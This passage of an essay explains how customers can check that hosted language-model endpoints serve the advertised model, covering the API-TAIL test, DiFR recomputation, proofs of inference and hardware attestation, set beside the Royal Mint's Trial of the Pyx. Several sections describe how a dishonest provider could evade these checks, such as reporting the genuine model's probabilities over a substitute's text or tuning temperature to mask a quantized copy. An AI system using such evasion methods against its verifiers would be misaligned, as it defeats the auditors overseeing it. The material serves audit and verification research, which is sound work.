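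Their lists for two open-weight models, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B and Google's Gemma-4-31B, have 16 to 19 configurations each. These include several temperatures, five combinations of penalties, a default system prompt, and copies of the model with 8-bit and 4-bit weights.

### How API-TAIL works

The test distinguishes a change in settings from a substituted model by how each affects the replies. A change in temperature makes all the replies somewhat more or less likely under the advertised model. If a provider sends one request in ten to another model, nine replies in ten are unaffected, but some of the rest may contain words that the advertised model would hardly ever produce. API-TAIL adjusts for the general shift and then looks for individual replies that are still unusually unlikely.

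**1. Scoring each reply.** The auditor runs the advertised model on the returned text and notes the probability it gives to each token. The surprisal of a token is the negative logarithm of this probability, so unlikely tokens have high surprisals. If sₜ is the surprisal of token t, Hₜ the value expected at that point and σₜ² its variance, the score of the whole reply at temperature T is

z(T) = Σₜ (sₜ − Hₜ) / √( Σₜ σₜ² )

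If a vocabulary has three tokens with probabilities of 67, 24 and 9 percent at every step, their surprisals are 0.41, 1.41 and 2.41, with an expected value of 0.83 and a variance of 0.42. A reply of ten tokens should have a total surprisal of about 8.3, with a standard deviation of about 2.1. If the three tokens appear seven, two and one times, the total is 8.1 and z is about −0.1, which is ordinary. If they appear three, three and four times, the total is 15.1 and z is 3.3.

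**2. Fitting the temperature.** The unusual reply would score only about 1.9 if the provider had used a temperature of 1.8 instead of 1, because unlikely tokens are more common at high temperatures. The auditor doesn't know the provider's temperature, so the test tries every value from 0.30 to 1.80 in steps of 0.01 and keeps the one that brings the sum of all the replies' scores closest to zero. In one set of trials with a true temperature of 0.5, the average fitted value was 0.498 for honest replies. When a substitute wrote a tenth of the replies, the average rose only to 0.567, which was too small a change to hide the strange replies.

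**3. Counting.** The auditor counts the replies that still score above 3. If the scores of honest replies followed a bell curve exactly, about one in 740 would be above 3.

**4. Setting the threshold.** Penalties and system prompts change replies in ways that a fitted temperature cannot fully account for, so some permitted configurations produce more high scores than others. The auditor generates replies under each permitted configuration on a trusted copy of the model and simulates 2,000 honest audits. For each configuration, the auditor finds the number of high scores that no more than 5 percent of the audits exceed. The largest of these numbers becomes the threshold, and an endpoint fails if it exceeds the threshold. For audits of 200 replies, the thresholds ranged from 5 to 8.

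An audit of 200 requests cost less than 16 cents, not counting two to eight minutes of computing on one graphics chip. Like the rank-based test, it needs a copy of the weights, so outsiders can't use it on closed models.

### What it detected

Mei and colleagues tried the test on 26 endpoints that they considered honest, 17 for Qwen and nine for Gemma. They used replies of at most 30 tokens and, separately, replies of up to 400 tokens with the provider's default settings. In audits of 200 requests, the highest false-alarm rate at any endpoint was 6.9 percent, and most were below half a percent. They classed the endpoints as honest based largely on the providers' own statements and a short check that the endpoints obeyed the temperature setting, but a provider that secretly served something very different would probably have stood out.

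To measure the test's power, Mei and colleagues mixed genuine replies with replies from other models. The table shows how often the test flagged an endpoint when a substitute model had answered 10 percent of 200 requests.

| Model on sale | Substitute | Short replies | Long replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller sibling | 83% | 99% |
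| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a cheaper sibling | 73% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from another provider | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from the developer's own platform | 42% | 0% |
| Gemma-4-31B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B | Qwen3.8-27B | 99% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B | Gemma-4-26B-A4B, a cheaper sibling | 89% | 100% |

The power is at least 69 percent in 13 of the 16 settings, which is very good for such a low substitution rate. The other three results are weak, and all come from the previous release of the same model.

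Model Equality Testing and the rank-based test had zero power against the closest substitutes in the short-reply trials. Neither was designed for thresholds set over a range of permitted configurations, but Mei and colleagues had adapted both to use the same range. Both tests compare the replies as a group, so a threshold that allows for every permitted temperature and penalty also allows for the small shift caused by a few substituted replies. API-TAIL has the same problem without its fitted temperature. When Mei and colleagues fixed the temperature at 1, its power against the main substitutes fell to zero in three of the four sets of trials.

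### A gap that more requests do not close

Collecting more replies usually helped. With 400 requests instead of 200, the test's power to detect the previous Qwen release from the other provider rose from 33 to 62 percent for short replies and from 69 to 93 percent for long ones. The auditor recalculates the threshold for each sample size, so it doesn't simply double with the sample as the old remedy did.

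But when the previous release came from the developer's platform and the replies were long, the power stayed at the zero shown in the table even with 400 requests. At a substitution rate of 25 percent, it was still only 4 percent with 100 requests and 7 percent with 200 or 400.

The shared error in the coin formula suggests an explanation, though Mei and colleagues do not make this comparison. Suppose that a share a of replies score above 3 under the most unusual permitted configuration, but only a share b under the configuration that the provider actually uses. If a share q of the substitute's replies score above 3, the provider can raise the substitution rate to

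ρ = (a − b) / (q − b)

before its replies look any stranger than the permitted limit. With invented values of a = 2 percent, b = 0.2 percent and q = 20 percent, this comes to about 9 percent. The auditor could send a million requests, and the endpoint would still fail no more often than an honest one with the unusual configuration. Here a − b works like β: it is an allowance for honest differences that a dishonest provider can use up. The previous release on the developer's platform may simply have had a very low q, perhaps because the platform's default settings excluded unlikely words.

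A shorter list of permitted configurations would reduce this gap, but the test would also flag more honest providers. Mei and colleagues had found that the endpoint of Qwen's own developer applies a presence penalty of about 1.5. When they took the five penalty configurations off the list, the test flagged this endpoint in 26.9 percent of the short-reply audits. In those audits, a customer would have had good statistical grounds for accusing the developer of not serving its own model.

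The list can also be too short to cover a provider that hides nothing. One provider openly adds its own system prompt to Qwen and, like many others, advertises 8-bit weights. The test still flagged it in 79 percent of audits with short replies and 99 percent with long ones. The list included a default system prompt, but evidently not one with a similar effect.

### Whether a quantized copy is the advertised model

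A provider that advertises 16-bit weights and secretly serves a 4-bit copy is cheating by Cai and colleagues' definition, but honest by Mei and colleagues' definition if the copy is on their list. In that case, API-TAIL would flag the provider in at most about 5 percent of audits, because its threshold is set to that limit.

A rule that tolerated no loss of precision would be hard to apply. Zhang, Zhang and Qin used their random-string test to compare providers that sold the same model, and it found measurable differences in 14 of 15 pairs. They attribute these to quantization and to variations in the low-level software that does the calculations. A measurable difference therefore isn't enough to accuse a provider of fraud.

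What the provider has told its customers matters more. Of the 26 endpoints that Mei and colleagues considered honest, 14 advertised 8-bit weights, four advertised 16-bit weights and eight did not state their precision. Customers of the 14 get the precision that was advertised. If one of the four switched to 8-bit weights, its claim would become false, even if nobody could tell from the replies. Customers of the other eight can hardly say which precision they were promised, and because 8-bit weights are so common in this market, serving them under the model name alone seems reasonable. Serving 4-bit weights without disclosing it is harder to defend.

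The test won't necessarily detect a configuration that is taken off the list. The list covers one 4-bit format but not another, FP4, which eight further endpoints used. The three that served Qwen passed nearly every audit. The five that served Gemma passed with short replies, but with long ones the test flagged them in 2 to 53 percent of audits. Four of these five also ignored the temperature setting, and one of them added its own system prompt, so the low precision may not have been the cause. The test flagged the fifth, which had no other irregularity, in 13.5 percent of audits.

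Zhang, Zhang and Qin instead exclude changes in temperature, decoding or reasoning effort from auditing, because a gateway that charges by the token makes no extra profit from them. This rule is workable for finding fraud, but it leaves out changes that can matter a lot to customers, such as the resellers' apparent cuts to Gemini's thinking. A hospital would probably care more about those cuts than about rounded weights.

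### Who should write the list

The law sets a coin's remedy before the trial. Parliament set it for the gold sovereign, and the Crown sets it for newer coins by proclamation, on the advice of the Privy Council. The jury applies these figures but can't change them, and anyone can look them up. The king was not always disinterested, since he profited when the standard fell, but the mint master could not widen the remedy on his own.

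No such authority exists for hosted models. In API-TAIL, the auditors wrote the list themselves and included penalties because real providers use them. This keeps false alarms low, but it also makes any common practice among providers acceptable. If most of them moved to 4-bit weights to save money, the same reasoning would put every 4-bit format on the list.

Providers know best which settings they need, but they have an interest in a long list of permitted settings. The model's developer could publish a list with the weights and state which quantized copies it considers equivalent, ideally with test results for each. But developers often sell access to their own models, and could write the list so that rival providers fail. An outside body that consulted both would have less stake in the result, but it would have to keep up with new models and formats every few weeks.

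Customers do not all need the same list of permitted deviations. Coinage law has a narrow remedy for gold and a wide one for small change, and model serving could have a similar division. Someone who uses a model to sort emails can accept a 4-bit copy. A researcher who publishes benchmark results, or a company that relies on the model to refuse certain requests, may need the exact weights and no hidden instructions.

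The most useful step may be for each provider to declare the configuration it uses. The auditor could then set the threshold for that configuration alone instead of the most unusual one on the list. Suppose a substitute answers 20 of 200 requests, and each of its replies has a 35 percent chance of scoring above 3. With the threshold of 7 that applied to short Qwen replies, the test would flag the endpoint about 45 percent of the time. If honest scores followed a bell curve exactly, a threshold of 1 would be enough for the declared configuration, and the test would flag the endpoint more than 99 percent of the time. Real scores don't follow the curve exactly, so the gain would be smaller. Providers would also have to update the declaration whenever they changed a setting, and some would not want to reveal their system prompts to competitors.

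## Checks made inside the provider's system

A declared configuration helps an auditor only if the provider keeps to it, and an auditor often can't tell from text alone. The rank-based test, for example, hardly ever detected an 8-bit copy. An auditor can learn much more if the provider shares some of the numbers the model computed for a reply, lets someone repeat the calculation, or runs the model on hardware that certifies what is loaded. These checks are more like watching the metal go into the melting pot than assaying the finished coin. They also require the provider's help, so a provider with something to hide can refuse.

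### Token probabilities

Each token in a reply is a single random draw, so it reveals little about the probability behind it. Suppose the advertised model gives a token a probability of 30 percent and the substitute gives it 31 percent. An auditor who counts how often the token appears would need about 23,000 replies to tell the two models apart with a false-alarm rate of 5 percent and a power of 95 percent. If the provider returns log probabilities, the auditor sees the difference in the first reply, where the token's value is −1.204 for the advertised model and −1.171 for the substitute.

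To use these numbers, the auditor runs a trusted copy of the model on the same prompt and reply, then compares the log probabilities token by token. They should agree closely, but not perfectly. When Cai and colleagues ran the same models on two types of Nvidia chip and with different serving programs, the log probabilities varied even in this controlled setting. An auditor has to measure this variation before treating a difference as suspicious. Cai and colleagues consider log probabilities the strongest software-based evidence available, but not accurate enough to be conclusive.

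The amount of evidence also depends on the provider. In March 2025, OpenAI and DeepSeek returned log probabilities for up to 20 candidate tokens at each step, while Together AI and Cohere returned only one.

A dishonest provider can report false numbers. It could return genuine log probabilities only when it suspects an audit, as Cai and colleagues point out. It could also use a cheap model to write the reply, run the genuine model over the finished text and report the genuine model's probabilities. Every number would then match the one from the auditor's copy. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes this weakness in a related check, which shows that the genuine model could have processed the text but not that it wrote it.

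Running both models costs more than running the cheap one alone, but it can still save the provider money. A model reads finished text three to five times as fast as it writes new text, because it can process many tokens at once when reading. With the invented costs used earlier, $2 per million tokens for the genuine model and $0.50 for the substitute, having the genuine model read the substitute's text would add about $0.40 to $0.67 per million tokens. The provider would spend $0.90 to $1.17 instead of $2.

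The auditor might still notice that the reply contains too many words to which the genuine model assigns low probability, but a provider can hide this too. Karvonen and colleagues took a 4-bit copy of Llama 3.1 8B, whose replies had a slightly higher average surprisal than the original's, and lowered its temperature from 1 to 0.89. The averages then matched, and a test based on them did little better than chance.

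### Why two honest runs differ

A verifier who has the weights could instead rerun a recorded request and compare the replies, but they often differ even on the same hardware and software. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment by Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, which sent one prompt to a Qwen3 model 1,000 times and got 80 different replies, even at a temperature of zero.

The cause is rounding. For example, a computer that keeps only three significant digits can get two different answers when it adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. If it starts with 0.4 + 0.4, it gets 0.8, and adding 100 gives 100.8, which it rounds to 101. Real chips keep more digits, but the order of addition still affects the last ones.

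A server processes many customers' requests together, and the number of requests can affect the order in which it adds numbers. The same request can therefore produce slightly different token scores at busy and quiet times. As with border inputs, this mainly matters when two tokens are nearly tied. Once one token differs, the model continues from different text, and the rest of the reply may differ completely.

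Special software can make a chip add numbers in a fixed order, which makes replies exactly repeatable on one type of hardware. But providers use different chips and programs, so a verifier usually has to tolerate some differences in the replies.

### How DiFR compares tokens

Token-DiFR, a method by Karvonen and colleagues, removes the intended randomness and measures the variation that remains. The provider draws tokens with a random-number generator, which always produces the same sequence from the same starting number, or seed. A verifier who knows the seed can reproduce every draw.

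Many serving programs draw a token by adding noise to each score and picking the highest total:

total for token i = zᵢ + T × gᵢ, where gᵢ = −ln(−ln uᵢ)

Here zᵢ is the token's score, T is the temperature and uᵢ is a random number between 0 and 1. This procedure selects each token with exactly the probability given by the temperature formula. For the three-token vocabulary with scores of 2, 1 and 0 at a temperature of 1, a seed might produce the random numbers 0.44, 0.80 and 0.26. The noise is then about 0.20, 1.50 and −0.30, and the totals are 2.20, 2.50 and −0.30, so the provider returns the second token.

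The verifier doesn't have to write the reply again. It runs the model once over the recorded prompt and reply, gets the scores at every position, adds the same noise and notes which token has the highest total. Because it always continues from the recorded text, one early difference can't throw off the rest of the comparison. For each token, the verifier calculates

gap = (highest total) − (total of the token in the reply)

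If the tokens match, the gap is zero. For example, rounding might give the verifier totals of 2.21, 2.49 and −0.30 for three tokens. The second token still has the highest total, so an honest reply has a gap of zero. If the reply contained the first token instead, the gap would be 0.28, and for the third it would be 2.79. Rounding usually changes the choice only when two totals are almost equal, so mismatches in honest replies tend to have small gaps. The verifier caps very large gaps, averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the result with the average for honest runs.

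When the provider and verifier share a seed, more than 98 percent of an honest provider's tokens match the verifier's. A cheating provider is much less able to evade this check than a comparison of probabilities, because a substitute model's text can be plausible and still differ from what the seed should have produced.

### What DiFR detected

Karvonen and colleagues tested the method on three open models, using about a million tokens per configuration. The table shows results for the most difficult of the three, Qwen3-30B-A3B. Each figure is the probability that a batch of tokens from the altered system looks more suspicious than one from the unaltered system, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect detection.

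| What was wrong | 100 tokens | 300 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong seed | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 4-bit weights | 0.978 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 8-bit storage of intermediate results | 0.832 | 0.922 | 0.979 | 1.000 |
| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.528 | 0.556 | 0.624 | 0.769 |

A reply of a few hundred tokens is nearly enough to detect a 4-bit copy. According to Karvonen and colleagues, a few thousand tokens are enough to detect 8-bit weights as well.

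The result for temperature was weak because the verifier had accepted runs on two types of chip as honest, and for this model those runs differed from each other enough to hide a small change in temperature. When the verifier used the same chips and software as the provider, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect the change.

One honest setup produced a larger average gap than the 4-bit copy. Karvonen and colleagues ran the same Qwen weights with a different program, from Hugging Face, and the average gap was 0.06, compared with 0.05 for the 4-bit copy. Both averages leave out tokens that the sampling rules excluded. They decided not to count the Hugging Face runs as acceptable for this model, and write that users must judge for themselves which differences to tolerate. Like the Trial of the Pyx, recomputation needs someone to set a remedy, the deviation allowed before a sample fails.

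The method also detects some accidental faults. In one simulation, a bug made the software choose 1 percent of tokens at random from the two most likely, ignoring the model's scores. The ordinary average missed this in Qwen3-30B-A3B, but an average that counted only the largest gaps detected it perfectly with 10,000 tokens.

A second version, Activation-DiFR, compares activations, the intermediate numbers that a model calculates on the way to its scores. Full activations take up too much space, so the provider multiplies them by a random matrix that reduces thousands of numbers to a few, and the verifier does the same with its own. Two tokens were enough to detect 4-bit weights almost perfectly. The compressed numbers added less than one byte per token on matching hardware, but the most accurate setting needed 30 bytes per token when the chips differed. The provider has to modify its software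 to save these numbers, and the verifier can't tell from them how the provider chose the tokens. The provider could let a cheaper model write the text, then run the genuine model on it to produce valid activations.

### The closest match to opening the pyx

Recomputation is the check on a hosted model that most resembles the coin trial. The verifier recomputes a random share of the replies to ordinary requests, as the jury tests a random share of the coins made for the public. Karvonen and colleagues propose random spot checks of this kind. The sealed store described earlier could supply the replies if it also recorded the seed.

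The provider shouldn't keep this store itself, because it could serve a substitute all year, then use the genuine model to generate new replies to the same prompts before the verifier arrives.

If one reply is enough to expose a substitute, the earlier formula gives a sample of 300 replies for a substitution rate of 1 percent. At 500 tokens each, they total 150,000 tokens and would cost about 45 cents at $3 per million. Avoiding false alarms might require longer replies or more of them, but the cost should still be low.

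Recomputation has an advantage over an assay, which uses up the metal. Any number of verifiers can rerun the same reply, so if the provider disputes a result, someone else can repeat the test.

As with the rank-based test, the main obstacle is that the verifier needs the weights, so only the developer, or someone it trusts with them, can check a closed model. The provider also has to let customers set the seed and explain how its software draws tokens. Some providers generate text faster by having a small model propose tokens for the large one to accept or reject. Karvonen and colleagues outline a way to check such systems but have not tested it.

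At a temperature of zero there is no random draw, so an auditor can use Token-DiFR without a seed. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues did this with five providers of Llama 3.1 8B, comparing about 500,000 tokens from each with their own 16-bit copy. Groq's replies were close to the 16-bit reference. SiliconFlow advertised an 8-bit copy, and its replies differed from the reference about as much as an 8-bit copy's did. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more. Cerebras and DeepInfra used an older prompt format with an older system prompt, which probably explains much of the difference. A dishonest provider could pass such an audit by using the genuine model only for requests at a temperature of zero.

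### Cryptographic proof

A provider can also prove mathematically that it did the calculation correctly. It first publishes a commitment to the weights, a short string that fixes them without revealing them, much as a hash does. With each reply, it produces a proof that the reply follows from the committed weights and the customer's prompt. The customer can check this proof without rerunning the model. A zero-knowledge proof also keeps the weights secret, which would suit closed models.

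The drawback is that proving every step of the calculation takes the provider a lot of work. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) measured one such system, zkLLM, on Llama-2-7B. It took 388.3 seconds to produce a proof on a consumer graphics card. Karvonen and colleagues cite an estimate that proving a 2,000-token reply from a somewhat larger Llama model would take about 18 days.

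Anchuri and colleagues' own method checks only a small random part of the calculation. The server first commits to the trace, the list of all the activations that the model calculates for a request. It does this with a Merkle tree, hashing the pieces of the trace and then repeatedly hashing the results in pairs until one hash remains. To reveal one piece out of a million later, the server supplies only about 20 other hashes, which let the customer confirm that the piece was in the trace when the server committed to it.

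The customer then picks a random path through the network, from an output back to the input. At each point on the path, the server reveals an activation, the activations that fed into it and the weights that connect them. The customer checks that

aⱼ = φ(Σᵢ wᵢⱼ aᵢ)

where aⱼ is the activation, aᵢ are those that feed into it, wᵢⱼ are the weights and φ is a fixed function. For example, take two inputs of 0.5 and 2 with weights of 0.4 and 0.1, and let φ leave positive numbers unchanged. The result should be 0.5 × 0.4 + 2 × 0.1 = 0.4. If a substitute used a weight of 0.5 instead of 0.4, its trace would contain 0.45, and the check would fail. The order of the steps is essential. The server must commit to the trace before it learns the path, just as the Mint must lock up its coins before the jury chooses which ones to assay.

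| Llama-2-7B | zkLLM | Random path |
|---|---|---|
| Time for the provider | 388.3 seconds | 5.8 milliseconds to commit |
| Size of the proof | 183 kilobytes | About 3.4 megabytes |
| Time to check | 2.36 seconds | 12.44 milliseconds |

The commitment is about 67,000 times as fast as the full proof, but the guarantee it gives is much weaker. It covers a server that runs a different model and honestly commits to that model's trace. In experiments with Llama-2-7B and its chat version, whose weights are very similar, the traces differed measurably on the random paths tested. Several attempts to forge a matching trace failed, but Anchuri and colleagues don't claim that every forgery would fail.

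A server that can falsify the trace arbitrarily is harder to catch. If it alters one activation in a layer of 4,096, a random path has at most a 1 in 4,096 chance of hitting it, and the customer would need to check about 12,000 paths for a 95 percent chance of finding it. Anchuri and colleagues leave this problem open for language models, and they leave quantized models to future work because a cheat could exploit their rounding errors. Each check also reveals some weights and activations, so the method in its current form doesn't suit developers who want to keep them secret.

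### Attestation, from the chip to the answer

Attestation avoids both rerunning the model and proving the calculation. The provider runs the model in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a shielded part of a computer whose memory the chip encrypts. Even the owner of the computer should be unable to read or change what happens inside. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a prototype for a small Llama model. An answer from it comes with a chain of evidence:

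1. The hardware holds a secret key that nobody should be able to extract. The hardware's maker publishes the matching public key, which anyone can use to check signatures.
2. When the protected machine starts, the hardware hashes the software that it loads. It signs the result, called a measurement.
3. The measured software loads the weights and hashes them. If the hash is not the expected one, it stops.
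4. For each request, the software returns the answer with a signed record that links the hash of the weights, the prompt and the answer.

A customer must check the software that calculated the hash of the weights as well as the hash itself, since a dishonest program could load one model and report the hash of another. To do this, the customer compares the software's measurement with that of a published program, which outsiders can inspect. The measurement is only as reliable as the hardware's signature on it, so the customer must check that too, and trusts the hardware's maker instead of the provider.

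If the chain holds, the customer knows the hash of the weights that produced the answer, but not whether those are the weights that somebody evaluated. If a provider loaded a copy that refuses nothing, the hardware would correctly certify that copy's hash. Someone has to publish the evaluated model's hash, just as the Treasury had to give the jury the right plate.

Schnabl and colleagues solve this by running the evaluation in a TEE too. The result goes into a public log together with the hashes of the model, the test program and the questions. A customer can then check that the model that answered is the one that got the published score, without the developer having to reveal the weights or the evaluator having to reveal the questions.

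If Prime Intellect had used such a system in November 2026, the intruder's weights should have produced a different hash at once, and a customer's program could have rejected the answers. None of the text-based tests offers this protection. But a harmless update would also have changed the hash, and attestation cannot distinguish the two cases.

Quantizing a model changes its hash, so the copy no longer matches the original. Schnabl and colleagues let a trusted execution environment make the quantized copy and certify that it came from the original, so that customers can accept both hashes. The certificate doesn't show that the copy performs as well as the original. In their tests, a 4-bit copy of Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered 51.4 percent of the questions on MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark, while a 16-bit version on a graphics chip correctly answered 58.9 percent. Part of the gap may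 come from other differences in the setup.

### What attestation costs

The prototype was expensive because it ran on ordinary processors. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $2.61 on similar processors without the protection and $0.12 on a graphics chip. Newer graphics chips have their own protected modes, which are far cheaper to run. Cai and colleagues ran an 8-billion-weight Llama model on one Nvidia H100 with and without protection. With 64 requests at a time, protection lowered output by about 3 percent, from 971 to 943 tokens per second, and the first token took 79 milliseconds instead of 68. With a single request, protection lowered output by about 15 percent.

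The engineering may cost more than the computing. Ristea and Mavroudis note that a large service would need suitable hardware and a system for managing keys. Some companies have adopted the technology anyway because it also keeps prompts private. According to *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026), Phala, NEAR AI and Venice already sell this "private inference", and OpenAI said in November 2026 that it was testing it.

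### How attestation fails

An attacker who gets hold of the hardware's secret key can forge the whole chain. In 2025, researchers extracted such keys from Intel's older SGX technology. Phala acknowledged that this allowed forged certificates and moved to newer technology from Intel and Nvidia. But Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) reports a cheap physical attack that defeats the latest protections from all three major chipmakers, including the kinds Phala chose. The attack requires access to the machine, which most outsiders lack but the provider has, and the provider is the party that an audit for substitution is supposed to check.

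The hardware's measurement can also miss settings that affect which code runs. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes a security audit that found 28 problems, eight of them severe. One was that the system loaded some settings after the hardware had taken its measurement. A malicious insider could have used those settings to run other code without changing the measurement.

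In November 2026, intruders compromised protected deployments at two providers. At Phala, according to Miller, the affected server was running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection, and the intruder had also broken into a system outside it. At NEAR AI, the protection was on, but the software inside it had flaws and lacked a password that it should have had. An intruder ran code there between 6 and 8 November. (Phala had a separate incident on 1 June, when a flaw in its management system let an outsider change other customers' protected machines. In its *Post-Mortem* (2026), Phala says that it reversed all the changes.)

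Neither November case involved forged signatures, so neither is evidence that the hardware failed. The Phala case shows that a provider can sell attested service and still run an unprotected server. Customers can detect this only if their programs check for a valid certificate on every connection and refuse to continue without one. Even a careful check would not have helped at NEAR AI, because a certificate identifies the software a machine loaded but can't show whether it is safe. Someone who can run code inside the machine might also be able to change its answers without invalidating the certificate.

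Published code at least gives outsiders a chance to find such flaws. Volunteers at teemoon, a company that makes an app for NEAR AI, had noticed the missing password in August but overlooked the other flaws that made it dangerous. Miller knows of only one professional audit, from 2025, of the software these private-inference services use.

### Comparing the methods

| Method | Access needed | Certainty | Cost | Closed weights |
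|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Log probabilities from the provider, and a copy of the weights | Low if the provider may report false ones | One pass of the model over each reply checked | Only for someone trusted with the weights |
| Recomputation (Token-DiFR) | Weights, seed and sampling method | High after a few hundred to a few thousand tokens | One pass over each reply checked, with no extra work for the provider | Only for someone trusted with the weights |
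| Full cryptographic proof | A published commitment to the weights | Very high for the calculation | Minutes to days per reply | Yes |
| Random-path check | Commitments to the weights and the trace | Good against another model's honest trace, unproven against forgery | Milliseconds and a few megabytes | Not yet, because it reveals some weights |
| Attestation | Special hardware, published code and published hashes | High if the hardware and the measured software are sound | About 3 percent of output on a busy chip | Yes |

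For closed models, attestation is the only practical choice on this list unless the developer lets a verifier use the weights. The developer could do so without handing them over, by letting the verifier rerun recorded replies on a separate protected machine. Combining attestation with these reruns would also help detect intruders, because replies altered on a machine with a valid certificate should fail when the verifier reruns them elsewhere.

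## Who tests, who judges and what a failure costs

Every method of checking a hosted model relies on people to choose the reference, keep the evidence safe, decide whether a mismatch is serious and act on it. At the Trial of the Pyx, the law gives these jobs to different people and makes one named official responsible for the result.

### Who holds what

The *Coinage Act 1971* and *The Trial of the Pyx Order 1998* divide the work like this:

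| Job | Who does it |
|---|---|
| Setting coins aside and sealing the packets | The Royal Mint |
| Keeping the trial plates and standard weights | The Secretary of State, through the Department for Business and Trade |
| Calling the trial and requesting a jury | The Treasury |
| Counting, weighing and assaying | A jury, normally from the Goldsmiths' Company |
| Presiding and swearing in the jury | The King's Remembrancer |
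| Answering for the result | The Chancellor of the Exchequer, as Master of the Mint |

The Mint therefore can't adjust the plate to suit its coins, and the jury can't choose which coins go into the pyx. The Mint has its own copies of the standard weights, but it and the Secretary of State must together compare them with the originals at least once a year. After the trial, the King's Remembrancer files the signed verdict, and the Treasury must publish it in the London Gazette.

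The separation is not complete. The Chancellor runs the Treasury, which appoints the Mint's chief executive, sets the date of the trial and asks for the jury. The jurors also have dealings with the Mint. An older page by the Goldsmiths' Company quotes its deputy warden on the Company's "close relationship" with the Mint, which includes hallmarking other products for it. According to Grice, the head of the Company's Assay Office, which makes the measurements, sits on the jury and so has a say in the verdict. None of this shows that a jury has ever favored the Mint, but a skeptic would want to know about it.

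Until the reign of Elizabeth I, juries included other citizens of London as well as goldsmiths. In 1580 she made the Goldsmiths' Company solely responsible for them, which probably made juries more skilled but left out people who only used the coins.

### Whether the accused may watch

Newton thought that the Mint's officers should be present at the trial. He gave his reasons around 1701 in a memorandum, published as *Three holograph drafts of MINT00165 (Mint 19/1/307-8)*. He argued that the trial was part of a contract. The master had agreed to let others open the pyx and assay the coins only if he was present, so he thought a trial held without him would not bind him.

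Newton called the goldsmiths a jury "of enquiry not of judgment". They weighed and assayed the coins and reported what they found, without hearing witnesses or debating evidence. He wrote that the officers could not influence a pair of scales and could only point out when someone had done a test badly. He also feared that private trials would put the Mint at the mercy of the Goldsmiths' Company and its interests.

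Newton was Master of the Mint, so he was arguing for his own right to watch. One of his suggestions would also have weakened the trial. He thought the verdict would carry more force if the jury had to repeat its assays until the Mint's officers were satisfied too. Suppose that bad metal has a 10 percent chance of passing any single assay because of measurement error. If the jury repeats the assay up to five times and stops at the first pass, the chance rises to

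1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41 percent

Repeating a test is sensible only if the jury fixes the number of repeats beforehand and counts all the results.

An auditor who sends live probes to a hosted model should finish testing before telling the provider. Zhang and colleagues did not contact the resellers during their audit, because a warning could have changed how the endpoints behaved. The mint master could watch the trial without altering the sample, since his coins were already in the chest.

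The auditor should still hear from the provider before publishing. An accusation may rest on a wrong prompt format or an outdated reference, and often only the provider can explain the mismatch. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of leading AI companies, recommends giving companies a structured chance to correct factual errors without letting them influence the conclusions.

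### From a debt to a prison cell

Newton's drafts also explain what each result meant for the master:

| Result of the trial | Consequence for the master |
|---|---|
| Better than the standard | The king reduced the master's debt |
| Exactly standard | Neither side owed anything |
| Worse than the standard, but within the remedy | He owed the king the shortfall |
| Outside the remedy | "Fine & ransome" at the king's will |

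A master whose coins were slightly poor but within the remedy had done nothing wrong and was not punished, but he owed the king for the metal he had saved. Once they had settled the account, the master received a formal discharge that protected him from further claims about his coinage up to that day.

The debt made sense only while the master gained from light coins. In the query published in *Newton and the Mint*, Newton points out that a new act had made the master pay the whole pound of silver to the importer who brought it, however many shillings it came to. The master's contract still contained the old clause. If he cut 63 shillings from a pound instead of 62, he might have to give the extra shilling to the importer and also owe it to the king.

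A master could go to prison for a serious failure. The Goldsmiths' Company records that the master was imprisoned for six weeks in 1318 after poor results. Failures are hard to count. In *The Trial of Pyx*, a Bank of England blog post, Cook (2024) names Newton in 1710 as the last master to be sanctioned. But the 1710 jury found Newton's gold within the remedy, so under Newton's own account of the rules he would have owed a debt at most. Known failures are evidently rare, but this is weak evidence of honest minting, since a master who stayed just inside a generous remedy would have passed every time.

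Cook also writes that the Chancellor can still be fined, removed or imprisoned. Neither the 1971 Act nor the 1998 Order as originally made provides for these penalties. Under the Act, an Order may set out "the proceedings (if any)" that follow a verdict, and the 1998 Order sets out only signing, filing and publication. The Act does allow up to two years in prison for melting down a current coin without a licence. Today a bad verdict would mainly damage the reputations of the Mint and the Chancellor.

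After the positive verdict of May 2026, the Goldsmiths' Company named Rachel Reeves as the Chancellor responsible. John Healey has since replaced her, taking his oath on 21 July (Privy Council, *John Healey sworn Chancellor of the Exchequer*, 2026). The next trial should cover coins from both their terms. Whoever is Chancellor when the jury reports will answer for all the coins, so nobody has to work out who was in charge when a particular one was struck.

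### When a trial becomes a ceremony

*The 2026 Verdict of the Pyx* (2026), in the coin collectors' newsletter The E-Sylum, reprints an account of the May hearing that opens with the news that Reeves "would not be sent to jail". The King's Remembrancer himself remarked that the robed proceedings could feel like the trial of the Knave of Hearts in *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, but the Assay Office had spent about three months beforehand testing coins with X-rays, plasma instruments and cupellation, the furnace step of a fire assay.

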